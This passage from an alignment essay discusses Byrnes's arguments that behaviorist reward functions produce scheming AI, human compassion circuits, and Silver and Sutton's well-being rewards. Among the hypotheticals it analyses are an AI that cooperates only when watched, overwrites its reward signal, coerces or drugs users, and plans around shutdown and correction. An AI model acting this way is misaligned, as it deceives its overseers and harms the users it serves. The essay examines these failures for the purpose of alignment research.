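The AI must also believe the offer, and it may suspect that developers will interrupt it and train it to behave differently. If they train it to refuse, it may only learn that such offers are traps. Højmark and colleagues found a similar problem when they put the conflict between graders and users in a prompt. In one transcript, chosen as an illustration, the model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that answer. A model could refuse direct reward for the same reason, so its refusal would be weaker evidence than a parent's,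 if the parent believes the offer and isn't being graded.

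## What else about human reward may explain lasting care

A language model in training nearly always has a grader, which usually sees only what the model writes or does, whereas nobody grades a parent who gets up at three in the morning to look after a child. This difference doesn't depend on whether the learner plans, and people's rewards and circumstances differ from those of machines in other ways too. If these differences keep people caring, a planner with the right kind of reward might also care, while a habit learner with the wrong kind might not.

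### Rewards for what a person thinks

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. A game score and a grader's mark on a model's answer are both behaviorist rewards. A non-behaviorist reward function also depends on what the agent is thinking. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that nearly all reward functions in AI research are behaviorist, and that they will eventually produce AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to misbehave.

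He argues that punishment for bad behaviour looks the same to the learner as punishment for getting caught. Suppose a babysitter gains 3 from watching television while the baby cries, and loses 10 if the parents find out. When the parents are next door, the chance of discovery is 90%, so ignoring the baby is worth 3 − 9 = −6 on average. When they are away for the weekend, the chance is 1%, so ignoring the baby is worth 2.9 on average. A babysitter who can tell the two situations apart will learn to ignore the baby only when the parents are away. A habit learner could learn this as well as a planner could.

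Setting traps by sometimes pretending to leave wouldn't help the parents much, because the babysitter would get better at spotting the pretence. Byrnes compares this to a prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes, but who would still want to leave if a riot left the front door open and the guards dead.

Now suppose the babysitter also gets a reward of −5 from knowing that the baby is crying alone. Ignoring the baby is then worth −11 when the parents are next door and −2.1 when they are away. The babysitter has a reason to go to the baby on both evenings, because the extra penalty doesn't depend on anyone finding out.

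Byrnes's own example in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* is more extreme. An all-powerful being offers him a button that would put an annoying speck of dust in the eye of an alien who lives too far away to ever affect him. He presses it because, in return, 100,000 people will never catch HIV. The offers get worse each day, and by the tenth day the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He refuses, even though nobody would ever know if he pressed it.

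An AI with a behaviorist reward function, offered a similar series of choices during training, would learn that harming others unnoticed brings reward. Byrnes says he differs because pressing the button does have a consequence for him. He would know that the aliens were suffering, and the thought would be as immediately unpleasant as stubbing his toe.

This doesn't necessarily support Herd's view that people refuse such offers because they want reward. If Byrnes wanted only to avoid an unpleasant thought, he could press the button and take a pill to forget the aliens. A signal planner would do that, so rewards for thoughts don't by themselves prevent reward-targeting.

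They can, however, teach a value planner about outcomes it will never observe. If the thought of distant suffering brings a negative reward, credit assignment can attach a negative value to the suffering. The planner could then refuse the button even if it had the pill. But credit might instead go to the unpleasant thought, just as it might go to a child's smile rather than the child. In that case, the planner would take the pill.

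In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, Batson (2009) hypothesizes that the sympathy people feel for someone in need produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. Byrnes's account is about where the sympathy comes from, while Batson's is about what it makes people want, so evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

A planner could have rewards of this kind. Byrnes thinks people are planners who have them, and a designer could in principle connect a machine's reward function to a probe that reads its internal representations. Byrnes considers such rewards necessary but not sufficient for a safe reward learner. Curiosity is also a non-behaviorist reward, and he thinks it makes an AI harder to align.

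Agents can also exploit rewards for thoughts. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes suggests that people imagine how they look to those they admire, perhaps 10,000 times a day, because imagined approval is slightly rewarding. A parent could enjoy picturing themselves as devoted while doing little for the child.

### Learning that stops when nobody is there

Ordinary learning should gradually wear away concern for someone who is absent. Inherited circuitry can respond to a crying child in the room, but it can't directly detect a miserable child across town. Suppose a parent has learned a value of −10 for the child being miserable, and thinks about the child's misery at work, where no reward of any kind follows. With a step size of 0.1, each thought shrinks the value by a tenth. The value would be about −3.5 after ten thoughts and −1.2 after twenty, so the parent would learn that the child's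 misery matters only at home.

Byrnes makes the same point about spiders. An inherited circuit can detect a spider you can see, but not one you only know is behind you. If the unpleasant signal stopped whenever the spider was out of view, you would learn to deal with spiders by closing your eyes.

He proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. Inherited detectors in the brainstem respond to crude signs of another person, such as a face or a voice, and switch on a signal he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). A learned predictor uses the parent's thoughts to predict when the flag will come on. With enough practice, the predictor can switch the flag on by itself when the parent merely thinks about the child.

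The flag helps to activate circuits for compassion, which produce a real reward signal. The parent at work therefore gets a reward of, say, −10 from the thought of the child being miserable. This matches the learned value, so the error is zero and the value stays at −10.

But the predictor might also unlearn its response, since at work there is no face or voice to confirm that it was right. Byrnes conjectures that the brain updates the predictor only when the inherited detectors sense that a person is there. At other times, the predictor would still respond to thoughts, but its learning rate would be zero. People would then learn compassion from those around them without unlearning it when they are apart.

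A commenter under *Neuroscience of human social instincts* gives a reason such unlearning might not happen anyway. Suppose you can tell that someone is about to suffer only because you know about computer security. You won't forget computer security to spare yourself the discomfort, because you also need it to pay for your house. This explains why the knowledge lasts, but not why foreseeing the suffering stays unpleasant. You could keep the knowledge and stop minding the suffering, as a hunter can understand an animal's fear and use it to catch the animal.

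Byrnes is confident about the inherited detectors and the learned predictors, and fairly confident that the brain controls what the predictors learn by directing attention and changing learning rates. He calls his specific circuits for compassion speculative and "oversimplified at best". He can only guess where in the brain the flag is, and he lists several ways the brain might stop the predictor from learning but doesn't know which is right. The May 2026 version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, is still a preprint and has "a sketch" in its title.

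An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes the theory as "far from validated in its details" but cites some evidence for its general outline. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, roughly where Byrnes puts the inherited circuits. Another study identified circuits in the hypothalamus that make isolated mice seek company.

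The essay's closest parallel to paused learning comes from songbirds. When a young bird practises alone, its dopamine neurons signal whether each note is closer to or further from the song it is copying. When it sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these signals. So a brain can turn learning down depending on who is present. However, the bird learns when it is alone rather than in company, which is the reverse of what Byrnes proposes for compassion, and copying a song is very different from caring about someone.

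Paused learning does not require a model-free learner. In Byrnes's account, people keep learning how the world works and keep planning while one small part of the system stops updating. A programmer could do the same by setting one learning rate to zero whenever no person was in view. It would be hard to detect people reliably and to make sure the predictor had learned the right thing from them.

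A pause also preserves mistakes. Someone with a fear of spiders may still have it after thousands of harmless encounters, because the thought of a spider triggers the alarm without any real danger. And what the pause preserves need not be kind. Ignoring many details, we can write the reward from Byrnes's compassion circuit as

reward = f × a × p

Here p is how pleased or distressed the other person seems, a is how much seems to be at stake, and f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. If the other person seems distressed, with p at −4 and a at 2, the reward is −8 for a friend (f = 1) and +8 for an enemy (f = −1). The same circuit would produce compassion for a friend and spite towards an enemy, and paused learning could help both last.

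Even if learning were paused, the device would still change the parent's values, because it fixes the reward signal regardless of what the compassion circuit contributes. But the predictor might remain intact, in which case the child's misery would hurt the parent again once the device was off.

### Limits on access and power

People also can't easily access their own reward circuits because, as Byrnes remarks, brain surgery is much harder than editing an AI's code. Like inexperience, this difficulty helps explain why few people wirehead, but it doesn't explain why the parent refuses the device.

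Easy access to its own learning and reward mechanisms might even help an agent that already cares. An AI could change its learning rates so that its care never faded, or inspect each change to its desires and undo the ones it didn't want, while a human parent can do little more than avoid temptation. Designers could try to keep a planner away from its own reward mechanism, but that alone wouldn't teach it to care about anyone.

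A more serious difficulty for the human case is that people's restraint may depend more on their limited power than on compassion. A commenter on Byrnes's *Perils* essay doubts that compassion explains most of this restraint, and suspects that at least 1% to 5% of people would keep pressing the alien button. People depend on one another to survive, and one person usually can't overpower everyone who might punish them. The commenter cites colonial Africa and the United Fruit Company's dealings with Latin America as cases where states and companies faced no such check and caused mass suffering. An AI much more powerful than people might not face one either.

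Byrnes agrees with nearly all of this. He uses human kindness to show that caring about others is possible, and doesn't claim that it is common. Another commenter objects that for most of history people lived alongside slaves and saw nothing wrong with slavery. Byrnes replies that we should expect indifference from a reward learner by default. Nobody needs a theory to explain why he doesn't care whether a tree has an odd or even number of leaves, but we do need to explain why people care about anyone they will never meet.

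The objection from power also applies less well to parents than to strangers. A baby can't retaliate or report anyone, and a parent could give less care in many ways without being caught. Courts and neighbours punish serious neglect, and some parents may hope their children will support them in old age. But these incentives don't explain why parents do far more than the law requires, or why people keep pets that will never look after them in return.

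Pope replies to worries about human restraint by pointing out that some people abuse power over others and some don't. If the same mechanism produces care in all of them, it must be stronger in some than in others, so a designer might be able to make it stronger still. On this view, it doesn't matter much if the average person would make a poor dictator, because the designer doesn't have to copy the average person.

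This is a reasonable answer to the claim that human care is necessarily too weak, but it leaves two problems. Some of the variation may come from upbringing or circumstances, which a designer couldn't reproduce just by strengthening a circuit. And nobody has ever had as much power over others as a very capable AI might have, so even the most trustworthy people haven't been tested under those conditions. Byrnes asked a chatbot for rulers whom absolute power had not corrupted. It suggested Marcus Aurelius and Nelson Mandela, among others, but he admits he doesn't know much about any of them.

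It also isn't clear what a designer should strengthen. In the formula above, doubling a would double both compassion for friends and spite towards enemies. Byrnes describes an imaginary woman, Phoebe, who hardly reacts to people she glimpses or overhears but reacts strongly when someone looks her in the eye. People who look at her are usually thinking about her, so the circuit mostly trains her to want them to feel good about her. Strengthening that reaction would make Phoebe want admiration more but wouldn't make her kinder.

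### Rewarding a machine for human well-being

Silver and Sutton propose a more direct approach in their 2025 chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes. They would reward an AI based on measurements of the world chosen to suit the user's goal. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward could depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user could also report how satisfied they were, which the system would use to adjust how it combined the measurements.

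Byrnes objects that a capable agent would raise the measurements in ways the user would hate. It could attach the step tracker to a paint shaker, or drug the user to increase their hours of sleep. It could also force the user to exercise forever under threat of death. With forced exercise, unlike the paint shaker, the user would really take the recorded steps.

Suppose the reward function gives one point for each step the user actually takes, and the agent can choose among three plans. The numbers are invented.

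| Plan | Steps the user takes in a day | Reward signal |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest pleasant walks | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Force the user to walk all day | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Overwrite the reward signal | 0 | 1,000,000 |

A signal planner overwrites the signal. A function planner scores the plans by steps, so it gives the third plan 0 and forces the user to walk, as would a value planner that had learned to value steps. The last two would turn down a million points of reward to keep the user walking, so they pass the strict test for not being reward-targeting even though neither cares about the user.

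Silver's answer to this kind of problem is feedback. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, he discusses the thought experiment in which an AI is asked to make as many paperclips as possible and covers the world in them. He suggests that an AI whose overall goal was human well-being, and which understood people's signals of distress and happiness, would change course as soon as the paperclips began to upset people. He adds that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making such a system safe will take an enormous amount of research.

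Feedback could work well on an agent that doesn't foresee it. For example, the user complains after the first forced walk, the reward function changes, and the agent learns to stop. But a planner might expect the complaint and prevent it. If its reward depends on signs of happiness, it could threaten people until they smiled, or alter them so that they smiled more. Planning makes a reward learner more dangerous here, even though the agent still isn't trying to wirehead.

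Silver and Sutton might reply that their system is more flexible than this, because it uses feedback to choose among many reward functions. Byrnes, who isn't sure he has understood this part of the proposal, pictures a system that adjusts the weights on 100 measurements. He argues that the flexibility doesn't help if a capable agent would do something terrible under every setting of those weights. He grants that developers today can usually deal with bad behaviour by switching an agent off and changing its reward, but he expects this to fail once agents can plan around it.

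Rewards that respond to thoughts might stop an agent from forcing the user to walk, since it would find the user's fear unpleasant to think about, but they might not stop it from giving the user a drug that made endless walking enjoyable. The agent would then correctly believe that the user was happy, and that thought would be rewarding. To withhold the drug, the agent would have to care about what the user wanted before taking it, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how the human reward function makes people care about one another.
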